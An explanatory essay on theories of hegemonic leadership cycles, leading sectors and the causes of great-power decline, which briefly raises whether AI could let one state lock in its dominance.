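# Hegemonic Leadership Cycles and Whether AI Could Lock In a Dominant Power

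## What is a hegemon, and why do some theorists expect its lead to end?

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules of the international system. The usual examples are nineteenth-century Britain, whose navy controlled the sea lanes that carried world trade, and the United States after 1945. Several schools of thought in international relations and economic history treat these two as the latest in a series. One state leads for a few generations, others catch up, and eventually a new leader replaces it, which in the past has happened after a very large war. Scholars disagree about who led before Britain, why leaders lose their position, and whether leaders change at regular intervals, but the political scientist George Modelski (1995) noted in *The Evolution of Global Politics* that rival writers' lists all end with Britain and then the United States.

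Scholars disagree about what "hegemon" means. Joshua Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, pointed out that some use it for military and political predominance and others for economic predominance. A few apply it to states that tried to dominate and failed, such as Napoleonic France, and not to the states that beat them. The word can also imply a judgement. Some writers picture a benign hegemon that contributes more than its share to keep order, while others picture one country exploiting the rest. Modelski avoided the word and wrote of "world powers". Rasler and Thompson, who work in the same tradition, write of a "system leader" in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*.

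These names have similar but not identical meanings. Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, reserves "hegemon" for a state that scores twice as high as its nearest competitor on an index of income per head and sea power, while a world leader only has to be ahead. Portugal had the strongest navy in the world in 1512, with 112 warships, but its income per head trailed that of Habsburg Spain and Genoa, so by this definition it was a leader but not a hegemon. Mandle classifies the United States today the same way.

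On the benign view, a hegemon supplies public goods, benefits that it cannot give to one country without also giving them to others. If a navy clears a sea of pirates, every merchant ship there is safer, whoever paid for the patrols. Because a country benefits whether or not it contributes, it has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Modelski accepted that leaders produce such goods but thought that people overstated their importance in the early cases. The Portuguese crown kept a monopoly on the profits of its discoveries, and the winners of the great wars shared the gains among themselves. The wider benefits appeared only over the longer run.

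When theorists of hegemony say that leaders decline, they nearly always mean relative decline, which is a falling share of world power or output. Absolute decline means becoming poorer or weaker than before. A country can be in relative decline while it grows richer. Suppose a leader produces half of the world's output, and over fifty years its economy doubles while everyone else's quadruples. Its share drops from a half to a third. The United States went through something like this. By the figures Mandle cites, it made about half of the world's manufactures after the Second World War, but it kept that share only through the 1950s, because western Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries.

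### Modelski's long cycle

The best-known attempt to find a regular pattern in all this is Modelski's *The Long Cycle of Global Politics and the Nation-State* (1978), which defines a cycle as a pattern in which a system returns to an earlier state regularly enough that one could in principle predict it. Modelski argues that world politics has followed such cycles since about 1500. Each lasts roughly a century and has four phases, each about a generation long. Mandle explains the shift from one phase to the next by how much international order states want and how much of it they can get.

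The cycle opens with **global war**, in which nearly all the major powers fight on and off for twenty or thirty years. States badly want order, but nobody can supply it. Modelski compared these wars to elections because coalitions form behind rival leaders and programmes, and the fighting decides between them. Sea power mattered more than land power in all five wars on the list, because armies could not get where they were needed without it.

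In the **world power** phase, one member of the winning coalition comes out far ahead. Britain had 66 percent of the world's warships in 1816, and the United States had 61 percent of the world's warship tonnage in 1945. Demand for order is still high, and the leader can now meet it. The leader writes the post-war settlement, and other states largely accept it because it carries out the programme the coalition fought for. Britain took the lead at the Congress of Vienna, and the United States founded the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund with its allies.

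**Delegitimation** follows from the leader's success. Once states feel secure, they see less reason to defer to the leader. They build up their own forces, and their politicians win support by opposing it. Fewer states want the order that the leader still supplies. The leader may also start to look weaker. Mandle's examples are Britain's unconvincing victories in the Crimean and Boer Wars, and the United States' defeat in Vietnam and the 1973 oil embargo.

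By the **deconcentration** phase, the leader has lost its commanding share of power and can no longer bear the burden of keeping order, or no longer wants to. Demand for order is also low. Other states regroup into new alliances, as the European powers did between 1879 and 1907, forming the two blocs that went to war in 1914. A strong challenger gathers the dissatisfied states around it, and the next global war begins.

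The list below gives Modelski's dates for each phase in the order just described, so the first pair of years is always the global war.

- Portugal: 1494–1516 (wars in Italy and the Indian Ocean), 1516–1540, 1540–1560, 1560–1580.
- The Dutch Republic: 1580–1609 (the Dutch war against Spain), 1609–1640, 1640–1660, 1660–1688.
- Britain, for the first time: 1688–1714 (the wars against Louis XIV of France), 1714–1740, 1740–1763, 1763–1792.
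- Britain, for the second time: 1792–1815 (the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars), 1815–1850, 1850–1873, 1873–1914.
- The United States: 1914–1945 (both world wars, counted as one), 1945–1973, 1973–2000, 2000–2026.

The main challengers were Spain, France (twice) and Germany, and Rasler and Thompson observe that the challenger has never won. The lead went instead to an ally of the old leader, passing from the Dutch to the British and later from the British to the Americans.

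The dates are less exact than they look. Mandle extends Britain's delegitimation to the end of the Boer War in 1902, while Modelski has its deconcentration starting almost thirty years before that. Goldstein complained that Modelski's early versions of the theory never explained why a full cycle should take about a hundred years rather than fifty or two hundred. Scholars also disagree about whether the cycles appear in the data at all. If the dates are taken at face value, the next decisive phase begins in 2026, and a new leader, or the same one again, is established around 2050. Modelski did not think this had to mean a war, and he hoped that a community of democracies could find another way to choose a leader.

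Modelski held that a state needs four things to become leader, or to win a second term: forces with global reach, which in the past meant an ocean-going navy; a lead economy, one that pioneers the fast-growing new industries of its time; an open society; and a willingness to deal with the world's problems. He had no separate theory of decline. A leader that loses its place has failed to qualify for a second term because it lacks one or more of these four things. Britain did qualify again, and Modelski declined to say whether one term or two was normal. So although his theory describes a cycle with regular phases, it does not strictly imply that a leader must fall.

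### Three other accounts

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that an open world economy needs one country to stabilize it, as Britain did from 1815 to 1913 and the United States did after 1945. Between the wars, Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was not willing to, and Kindleberger saw this as the main reason the slump of the 1930s was so severe. In a world of small and medium-sized countries, each one free rides, waiting for somebody else to steady the system, so there has to be, in the phrase that *Hegemonic stability theory* quotes, "one stabilizer". *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how other writers extended the argument to money, crediting the gold standard to British dominance and the post-war system of fixed exchange rates,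 which lasted until 1971, to American dominance. Robert Gilpin accepted the point about public goods but put more weight on state power, arguing that a hegemon builds an open order because the order serves its interests. The political scientist Timothy McKeown, whom Goldstein cites, doubted that hegemony explained much of the change in trade openness. He thought that trade opened up when the world was prosperous and closed when it was depressed.

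Gilpin also explained how hegemony ends, using a theory he traced back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) starts from the fact that power grows unevenly among states. The hierarchy of prestige, the division of territory and the rules of the world economy all reflect the balance of power when the hegemon set them up, and they stay the same as power shifts. The mismatch grows until some minor crisis sets off a war that settles who is in charge. Gilpin counted three such wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648, the wars of 1792–1815, and the First World War. He acknowledged that the theory cannot predict when the next war will come or who will start it, and compared it to the theory of evolution, which explains the past without forecasting the future.

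Power transition theory is close to Gilpin's account but focuses on the moment when a rising state catches up. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in 1958 and later developed it with Jacek Kugler. They picture the world as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and everyone else further down. Organski thought peace is safest when the dominant state is far ahead and most at risk when a rising state draws level, whereas many diplomats have thought that an even balance of power keeps the peace. The risk also depends on whether the rising state is content with the existing order, since a satisfied state has little reason to fight over rules that suit it. Charles Doran and Wes Parsons added a cyclical version, in which each great power's share of world capability rises and falls along a smooth curve and the risk of a major war is highest where the curve bends.

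World-systems theory comes from the Marxist tradition and studies the capitalist world economy as a single unit, which Immanuel Wallerstein divided into a rich core and a poor periphery that the core exploits. A hegemon is a core state whose firms are so efficient that they can outbid rivals even in the rivals' home markets. It gains this edge first in production, then in commerce, then in finance, and loses it in the same order. It is hegemonic only while it leads in all three, so hegemony is short and rare. Goldstein reports that Wallerstein found just three cases: the Dutch in 1625–1672, Britain in 1815–1873 and the United States in 1945–1967. The edge erodes because competitors copy the leader's techniques and wages in the leading country rise. Giovanni Arrighi, who worked in the same tradition, began the series earlier, with Genoa, and saw a leader's shift from trade and production to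 finance as the sign that it had passed its peak.

| Theory | What makes a leader | What ends its lead | Is war expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cycle | Victory in a global war, with the strongest navy and the lead economy | Other states stop wanting its order, rivals gain ground, and it fails to qualify again | Yes, about once a century so far, though Modelski hoped for a substitute |
| Hegemonic stability | Enough economic and military weight to supply order alone | Power grows faster elsewhere, and keeping order costs more | Kindleberger expected economic disorder; Gilpin expected a great war at no set date |
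| Power transition | The greatest national power, which Organski and Kugler measured by national product | A large rising state catches up | Likely, if the rising state is dissatisfied |
| World-systems | An edge in production, commerce and finance at once | Rivals copy its methods and its wages rise | Yes, a thirty-year war before each new hegemony |

The schools disagree about the past partly because they focus on different places. Wallerstein and Gilpin focused on land warfare in Europe, so they count the Thirty Years' War as a major turning point. Modelski doesn't, because he focused on the oceans.

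### Could any state keep its lead?

Lock-in is a state in which a power's dominance has become very hard for anyone to reverse. Modelski used the phrase in a weaker sense, for the rules of a post-war settlement rather than the leader's own position. He argued that a leader with a near-monopoly of sea power could help to lock in those rules for a generation or so, but that the monopoly also bred complacency. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (Wohlforth, 2014) summarises Gilpin's view that no state can expect to lock in a favourable share of power, because being a hegemon itself tends to move power towards others.

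Rasler and Thompson see no reason in principle why a technological leader could not stay ahead indefinitely, but they think it is unlikely. Other countries learn the leader's techniques however hard it tries to keep them secret, old industries run into diminishing returns, and firms still profiting from the last great invention are slow to invest in the next one. If that is right, the expectation of decline rests on a few patterns that have held every time, and it is an open question whether some new technology might break them.

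People now ask whether artificial intelligence could lock in a dominant power, and three terms come up often in that debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

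Portugal, the Dutch Republic and Britain all lost their lead, and the United States has a smaller share of world output than in 1945. Would a state that led in AI eventually lose its lead too?

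## How is a leading sector supposed to make a country the world's leader?

Modelski thought that a state needs a lead economy as well as a navy to become the world's leader. He and the political scientist William Thompson later explained how a country gets a lead economy and how that economy pays for the navy. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), they argued that bursts of innovation come in pairs with a global war in between, and that the country at the centre of both bursts becomes the leader.

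Each burst creates leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries that come from radical innovations and drive growth in the wider economy. Examples include cotton in eighteenth-century Britain and car-making in the twentieth-century United States. Every economy also has old industries that are growing slowly or shrinking. Overall growth speeds up only if the new industries grow fast enough to make up for the old ones, so a country that goes a long time without a new leading sector slows down.

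### Long waves and S-shaped curves

A long wave, or Kondratieff wave, is a supposed swing of 40 to 60 years in economic growth. It is named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff, who in the 1920s saw signs of such swings in price and output records for the United States, Britain and France. Later writers have attributed the swings to wars, wages, investment, generational change and many other causes. Thompson (2014) argued in *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* that researchers should settle on one main cause, the tendency of radical innovations to arrive in clusters, unless someone finds a better one. *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System* agrees and adds that researchers should look for the waves in the output of particular industries, not in GDP. This version of the theory is harder to refute, because finding no fifty-year swing in GDP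 would not disprove it.

A leading sector's output follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly in a start-up phase, while people learn what to do with the new technology, then quickly in a high-growth phase, and then levels off as the technology becomes routine. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, guessed that the learning takes about a generation, because one generation has to get used to a technology before the next can take it for granted. An old industry usually levels off while its successor is still starting up, so growth is slow in between. Long-cycle writers used to describe this as a regular up-and-down motion, but they now describe a series of separate S-curves, one for each cluster of industries, so the timing doesn't have to be exact.

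These are the industrial waves in Thompson's 2012 chronology. The question marks are his.

| Lead economy | Leading sectors | Start-up | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cotton, iron | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain | Railways, steam | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electronics | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 |
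| United States? | Information industries | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 |
| ? | ? | 2030–2050 | 2050–2080 |

Before 1740 the leading sectors were trades rather than industries. Portugal had gold from West Africa and then pepper from India, the Dutch had the Baltic trade and then the trade with Asia, and Britain, in its first term as leader, relied on sugar and other goods from America and Asia. Modelski and Thompson trace the series back to Song China in 930 and count eighteen waves up to 1973, with a nineteenth still under way. Few other students of long waves go back that far, and Thompson concedes that the evidence is much stronger after the Industrial Revolution.

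### From a new industry to world leadership

The process starts when one economy gets a cluster of radical innovations before any other. Inventions appear in many countries, but Thompson observes that the businesses that develop them commercially have tended to be in one place at a time. While rivals are still learning, those businesses have the market nearly to themselves and earn monopoly profits. According to figures in Thompson (1990), *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline*, the United States was making at least 95 percent of the world's motor vehicles by 1914 and still made more than half until 1958.

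A lead economy spends some of the profits from its leading sector on a navy. It sells its goods across oceans, so it has more to lose than other countries if somebody cuts the sea routes, and it can better afford to guard them. Aircraft and satellites later added to the global reach that warships gave it. The profits also eventually made lead economies a main source of credit for the rest of the world.

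The rise of a new lead economy also quickly changes the other powers' relative positions, and each begins to fear that rivals will shut it out of markets. Rasler and Thompson argue that this leads to global war when a land power is also trying to dominate Europe. Spain, France and Germany, the main challengers, each ended up fighting on two fronts, against big armies to the east and a sea power to the west that could draw on wealth from other continents. The lead economy had the money and ships to hold together the coalition against each challenger.

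Winning the war then helps the leader innovate again. Mobilization builds up its new industries, while the fighting exhausts most of its allies and rivals. In the American case, steel, chemicals and electrical goods grew before 1914, and cars, aircraft and electronics grew after 1945, with the two world wars in between. Thompson calls this pattern of growth surges before and after a global war "twin peaks". He calls the first surge the ascent wave and the second the catch-up wave.

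"Catch-up" refers to the other advanced economies, which learn to make the leader's goods as they recover. This shrinks the leader's monopoly profits. *Uneven Economic Growth and the World Economy's North–South Stratification* (Reuveny and Thompson, 2008) reproduces estimates of how other countries caught up with Britain. In 1830, new technology accounted for 32 to 40 percent of manufacturing output in Britain and only 6 to 10 percent in other developed countries. By 1913, the shares were 72 to 80 percent and 55 to 65 percent. In poor countries, the share was still only 10 to 19 percent in 1913, so only a small group of countries caught up.

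Other researchers accept most of these links but think they are looser. Joshua Goldstein argues that a long expansion gives governments surplus wealth, which makes a great war easier to pay for, and that the war then tends to bring on a contraction. Rasler and Thompson make the stronger claim that an expansion leads directly to a struggle for leadership, and that the outcome of the struggle makes the next expansion possible. The two accounts are hard to tell apart with only five global wars to study.

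### How do researchers measure a lead?

Thompson and his co-authors use three indicators:

- **Leading-sector growth** is how fast the leader's output in the leading sectors is growing.
- **Leading-sector share** is the leader's part of the total output that the major economic powers produce in those sectors.
- **Global reach share** is the leader's part of the major powers' combined naval strength.

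For the period since 1870, Reuveny and Thompson use railway track, steel, sulphuric acid (as a proxy for chemicals), electricity consumption, motor vehicles, semiconductors and, after 1973, information equipment. For each year, they average the leader's share across the sectors that count as leading that year.

As a made-up example, suppose steel and cars are the leading sectors. The leader makes 30 million of the major powers' 60 million tonnes of steel (50 percent) and 1.4 million of their 2 million cars (70 percent), so its leading-sector share is the average, 60 percent. Twenty years later it makes 36 million of 90 million tonnes of steel (40 percent) and 2.8 million of 5.6 million cars (50 percent). Its share has fallen to 45 percent, even though it makes a fifth more steel and twice as many cars.

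Rasler and Thompson change their measure of naval power as ships change. Up to 1654, they count armed, state-owned ocean-going sailing ships. After that, they count ships of the line with a minimum number of guns, which rises from 30 to 60. Naval spending and battleships enter the measure during the nineteenth century. After 1945, they count heavy aircraft carriers and later add nuclear attack submarines and sea-based nuclear warheads. A state with at least 10 percent of the total and operations beyond its own neighbourhood is a global power. A state with 50 percent or more is a world power, and only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have reached that level.

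A country's share depends on which countries are counted. Reuveny and Thompson's series end in 2000, and their industrial group consists of Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States. Their naval group after 1945 includes only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Updating the series would mean adding China, which would lower the American shares.

### What the numbers have shown

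In 1990 Thompson published a series of leading-sector growth rates from 1760 to 1985. He thought people disagreed about long waves partly because much of their evidence did not measure what the theories were about. Counting innovations was one alternative, but the existing lists put the zipper and the ballpoint pen alongside the jet engine. The rises and falls in Thompson's series closely matched the long-wave dates given by the economists Joseph Schumpeter, Simon Kuznets and J. J. van Duijn. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Thompson took his sectors from the economic historian Walt Rostow. Rostow had chosen them for their fast growth in particular periods, so some bunching of growth was bound to appear. Thompson did not think the series settled the matter, and statistical doubts about long waves remain.

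In studies from 2001 and 2004, which Thompson summarises, Reuveny and Thompson found that growth in the leader's leading sectors drives growth in its whole economy, and that both raise growth in the rest of the world. They also found that world growth slows the leader's growth, both in its leading sectors and in its whole economy. Thompson concluded that the leader "is negatively affected by its own success". This feedback is the closest thing the theory has to a mechanism for decline. The leader's innovations make other countries richer and more skilled, and these countries then compete away its advantage. If that is right, a leader can stay ahead only by starting new leading sectors as the old ones spread.

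Their 2008 paper looked at who benefits. It divided 56 countries into a rich North and a poor South and ran regressions on yearly data from 1870 to 2000. A country counted as northern if its income per head was more than a quarter of the highest in the world. Faster growth in the leader's leading sectors went with faster growth in the other northern countries, but only at the 10 percent significance level. The effect was also small, with ten extra points of leading-sector growth going with about 0.2 points of extra growth. The paper found no detectable effect in the South. A larger share of naval power for the leader went with faster growth in both groups, at the 1 percent level. Reuveny and Thompson read this as the benefit of international order, which reaches poor countries even when new technology does not.

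These regressions therefore support the idea that order is good for growth more firmly than the idea that the leader's industries drive everyone else's. They also cover only two leaders, Britain and then, from 1914, the United States.

### Thompson on energy

In his 2012 paper, Thompson argued that the theory had paid too much attention to new goods and not enough to the energy needed to make and run them. He drew on the energy historian Vaclav Smil's observation that each long upswing since 1775 coincided with new engines or new fuels: stationary steam engines, then steam engines on rails and ships, then steam turbines and internal combustion engines, then gas turbines. Britain led the world's shift to coal, and the United States led the shift to oil and electricity.

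Cheap energy matters because it lets a new product reach a mass market. *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* gives the car as the best twentieth-century example. Assembly lines made cars cheap to build, but without cheap and reliable fuel the car might have remained a luxury. The same essay sorts past leaders by whether they led in commerce, technology and energy. Portugal led only in commerce. The Dutch, with their peat and windmills, led in all three within Europe, and industrial Britain and the United States did so on a larger scale. This would explain why most scholars recognize Britain and the United States as hegemons, and some add the Dutch, but hardly anyone outside the long-cycle school includes Portugal.

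Thompson also proposed, only as a hypothesis, that the twin peaks are probably unequal, because the industries of an ascent wave have to work with the old energy supply, while those of the catch-up wave can build on what came before. Early British cotton mills, for example, ran largely on water power before coal took over. He also concluded that energy use can show when a lead is running out. British energy consumption per head rose almost sixfold between 1800 and 1900, peaked around 1910 and then stayed flat until after the Second World War. American consumption per head rose by 47 percent between 1950 and 1975, peaked in 1980 and then levelled off. Thompson thought this clearer than arguing about how much relative decline is significant, though he acknowledged that greater efficiency and the loss of manufacturing also flatten the curve.

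On this view, the next lead economy will probably be the one that leads the move away from fossil fuels. But only two leaders have overseen an energy transition, and the information industries took off without a new fuel. Thompson allowed that long waves might have depended on new fuels only in the age of coal and oil.

### Ding's objection

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the leading-sector account looks at the wrong stage of a technology's life. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, traces it to Raymond Vernon's theory of the product cycle, in which a firm invents a product, sells it at home and then abroad, and loses its monopoly profits when foreigners learn to make it. The leading-sector account treats a country like that firm. The country has a short period in which to profit from being first, and the benefits fade as the technology spreads.

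Ding says that the most important technologies work the other way round. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy, and needs other inventions before people can get the most out of it. Its benefits come as it spreads. The first electric generator practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electrification had little effect on overall productivity for about fifty years. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, and 55 percent in 1919. Factories had run all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts. Giving each machine its own motor required new machine tools and cheap electricity from large utilities, and engineers argued for years about whether it was worth doing.

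In Ding's view, the country that uses a new technology most widely gains the most, whoever invented it. Wide use depends on having many engineers who can adapt the technology to different industries. Such engineers are in short supply because each industry would rather wait for others to pay for the early work, and Ding thinks engineering schools and technical associations help solve this problem. His clearest example is chemicals. In 1913 Germany made more than 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, a near-monopoly in a leading sector. But the United States was the first to make chemical engineering a separate discipline, and American firms did better at using chemical processes in food, metals, oil refining and other industries, though most of that gain came after 1914. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book Ding developed from this argument, Wellisz (2024) writes that its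 main claim is that broad adoption of such technologies, not dominance in a few industries, decides which nations rise.

The two accounts make different predictions, so evidence can in principle decide between them.

| Question | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When does the technology raise growth most? | Early, while one country has a near-monopoly | Decades later, once many industries use it |
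| What does the rising country do better than others? | It invents the technology and dominates the new industry | It adopts the technology more widely |
| Where does productivity grow? | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| Which institutions matter most? | Research laboratories and firms that can dominate a market | Engineering schools and technical associations |

The best test would be a case in which one country dominates the new industry and another uses its products more widely. The leading-sector account is right if the first country pulls ahead in productivity, and Ding's is right if the second does. Ding examined Britain's rise, the American overtaking of Britain, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He concluded that diffusion was the better explanation in all three cases, and he attributes the American overtaking to the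 wide use of machine tools across American industry.

Thompson's indicators are not much help here, because they mostly measure who produces the new goods, not who uses them. An exception is electricity consumption, which Reuveny and Thompson count as an indicator of a leading sector. Ding thinks the big gains begin once a technology becomes routine, whereas Modelski and Thompson wrote that the pioneer's advantage disappears at that stage. The two theories therefore differ, although Reuveny and Thompson say that "general-purpose technology" is just another name for what they study.

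The two accounts also explain somewhat different things. Ding explains how one country overtakes another in productivity, but does not try to explain who ends up with the largest navy or who wins a global war. Monopoly profits could pay for a fleet in the early years of a technology even if wide adoption decides which country is richer forty years later. So a state could dominate a new industry, turn the profits into military power, and still fall behind economically.

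## Why have leading powers lost their lead?

Some proposed causes of decline lie within the leading country, and others lie in what other countries learn and do. A government can change its own budget and laws, but it has much less control over what foreigners learn.

### Imitation, and Britain's attempt to stop it

Imitation is the cause that nearly every school of thought accepts. A leader has to find out by trial and error which methods work, and followers then only have to learn those. If imitation is what ends a lead, a country should be able to stay ahead longer by keeping its methods to itself, which Britain tried to do for more than a century.

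*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major British laws passed between 1695 and 1799 to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. They covered textiles, metalworking, glass, pottery, clocks and mining. A 1749 law made it a crime to entice any kind of manufacturing worker abroad, and an Irish law of 1785 punished the recruiting of textile workers with a £500 fine and a year in prison. France still recruited British workers, and John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent decades obtaining British tools, samples and workmen for the French government. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes a series of Acts that Parliament passed in response.

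Machines were of little use at first without somebody who understood them. In 1783 a spinning mule, a new machine for making fine yarn, reached Philadelphia from England, but the mechanic Joseph Hague failed to assemble it. Samuel Slater, who carried the knowledge in his head, had more success. He left Derbyshire after reading that Pennsylvania had paid a textile mechanic £100, and ended up in Rhode Island. Clemson University's *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution* says that local blacksmiths made the metal parts for Slater's machines, using his knowledge of their dimensions and gearing. By 1810 Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut together had 94 small mills.

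By the 1820s, skilled people mattered less for copying machines. London engineers told a parliamentary committee that the French could copy the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, but manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought copying required a full-size machine. The committee reported in 1824 that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from emigrating, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, with exceptions for exporters who obtained a licence.

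Exporters also evaded the ban on machinery by shipping machines in separate pieces, each legal by itself. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records a speech in which William Gladstone, the minister who proposed repeal, argued that the ban now achieved little. When foreign manufacturers depended on smuggling, their machinery cost 50 percent more than British firms paid. By 1843 they could buy machines made abroad for 20 to 30 percent more. Legal imports from Britain would still carry freight and foreign duties, so Gladstone reckoned that repeal would cut their machinery costs by only 5 to 10 percent. Machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods, so the ban was adding 0.25 to 0.5 percent to the cost of foreign cloth.

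Gladstone also blamed the ban for creating competitors. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. In 1826 Manchester machine-makers had petitioned Parliament because they could not fill £20,000 of foreign orders, while foreigners were in the city hiring workmen to build the same machines abroad, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*.

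These figures come from people who wanted repeal. Opponents of repeal, such as Earl Stanhope, thought the government could have enforced the ban by making machine-makers report their customers. But Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy, and concluded that the policy became steadily more self-contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' ingenuity. The bans probably made copying slower and more expensive for a time, but they did not prevent it.

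Imitation did not end Britain's lead quickly. By the historian Paul Kennedy's figures, Britain made 1.9 percent of the world's manufactures in 1750 and 22.9 percent in 1880, 37 years after Parliament lifted the last ban on exporting machinery. Many of the industries in which Britain fell behind after 1870 were new ones, such as electrical goods, rather than old ones that foreigners had copied. Imitation explains why a leader's profits from an existing industry shrink, but not why the leader fails to start the next one.

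### Free riding on the leader

Free riding could also gradually weaken a leader, because countries that let it pay for keeping order can invest the savings in industry. In the 1980s, Japan relied on American protection and spent about 1 percent of its national output on defence, while the United States spent about 6 percent. If Japan invested the difference, the advantage would have added up over decades.

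The size of this effect is hard to establish. A leader benefits from its spending, including through a large say in the rules of trade and finance, and its allies often contribute in other ways, such as hosting bases. Not everyone agrees that the followers are the ones taking advantage. In *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, the sociologists Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) criticize theories built on public goods for explaining why hierarchies arise but not much about why they fall. Their own explanation is "inequality overshoot," in which a hierarchy benefits most of its members at first, but those at the top keep taking more until the others stop accepting it. They base much of this on the collapse of earlier states and empires, and it is less clear that it applies to a modern hegemon and its allies, which can leave without a revolution.

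### Leapfrogging

A country can also lose its lead because its firms sensibly turn down a new technology. The economists Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) modeled how this could happen in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. In their model, firms usually improve their methods through practice. The leading country makes the most goods, so it gets the most practice and its lead widens. Occasionally, though, a breakthrough arrives that everyone has to learn from scratch.

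Suppose that labour is the only cost and that a unit of goods sells for 1. With the old technology, workers in the leading country make 3 units an hour and earn 3 an hour, while workers in the following country make 1.5 units and earn 1.5. A unit therefore costs 1 to make in either country. Then a new technology appears that lets beginners in either country make 2 units an hour.

| | Leader | Follower |
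|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cost per unit, old technology | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 |
| Cost per unit, new technology at first | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.50 | 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 |

Switching would raise the leader's costs by half, so its firms stay with the old technology. It would cut the follower's costs by a quarter, so firms there switch and compete for workers, which pushes the follower's wage up to 2. With practice, output in the follower climbs from 2 units an hour towards 5, and wages climb with it. The follower overtakes the leader once its output passes 3. When it reaches 5, the old leader's workers are still making about 3 units an hour, because they had already made most of the gains that practice with the old technology could bring.

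The old leader's firms still don't switch, because their workers would start at only 2 units an hour with the new technology. Brezis and colleagues assume that firms learn from the experience of other firms in their country, but not from firms abroad. Each firm therefore does better to keep the cheaper old method while others gain the experience, so none switches. A well-informed government could solve this by paying firms to adopt the new technology early. Without such help, the old leader has to wait for another breakthrough. If a third technology started at 4 units an hour, firms in the old leader, where workers make 3, would gain by adopting it, but firms in the new leader, where workers make 5, would not. The two countries could then change places again.

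The paper's main historical case is the Dutch Republic in the eighteenth century. The Dutch were doing well from shipping, banking and trade, so cotton spinning did not attract them. The English were poorer and took it up. The paper reproduces the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per head in 1970 dollars. In 1700 it was $440 in the Netherlands and $288 in the United Kingdom. By 1820 it had fallen to $400 in the Netherlands and risen to $454 in the United Kingdom.

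Even in the model, overtaking happens only if the wage gap is large, experienced producers find the new technology worse at first, their old skills help little with it, and it has far more room for improvement than the old one. If the new technology in the example had started at 3.5 units an hour, the leader's firms would have adopted it at once. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it did not.

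Imitation and leapfrogging also rest on opposite assumptions about how easily know-how crosses borders. Imitation erodes a lead when know-how spreads easily, while leapfrogging needs it to stay where it is, since otherwise the old leader could copy the new one and soon catch up. The history of the spinning mule and Slater's mills lies somewhere in between, because know-how did cross the Atlantic, but mostly when skilled people brought it with them.

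### Causes inside the leading country

Gilpin thought that leaders also weaken themselves through the way they spend their income. He divided national income into protection, which is mainly defence, consumption by households and government, and investment. As rivals acquire similar weapons, the leader has to spend more on protection to keep the same advantage. Consumption rises as people get used to being rich, and a smaller share is left for investment. For example, a country that spends 5 percent of its income on protection and 75 percent on consumption has 20 percent left to invest. If those shares rise to 10 and 80, it has only 10 percent. Growth then slows, and there is less new income to cover further increases in protection and consumption.

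The Dutch Republic faced a similar squeeze. When its wars against Louis XIV ended in 1713, interest on war debts was absorbing most of the tax revenue of Holland, its richest province. But a leader can put off the squeeze by borrowing from abroad. The United States has invested more than it saved in nearly every year since the early 1980s because foreigners have been willing to lend it the difference.

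Kennedy's best-known argument, from *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), is that a great power takes on allies, colonies and bases while its economy is strong, and finds it hard to give them up when its share of world output falls. It then spends more on its forces than it can sustain, which weakens its economy further. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch". Habsburg Spain, for example, fought in the Mediterranean, the Low Countries and the Atlantic, and its crown stopped paying its creditors in 1557, 1575 and 1596. Kennedy thought the United States of the 1980s ran the same risk because it had inherited many commitments from decades earlier (quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*).

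*Lesson from five centuries of history*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, called the overstretch thesis "perhaps overly" simple. Overstretch usually begins after something else has already reduced the leader's share of output, so it explains why decline speeds up better than why it starts. Governments can also cut back, as the United States did after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By the end of the decade it had cut defence spending to about 3 percent of output and kept most of its alliances.

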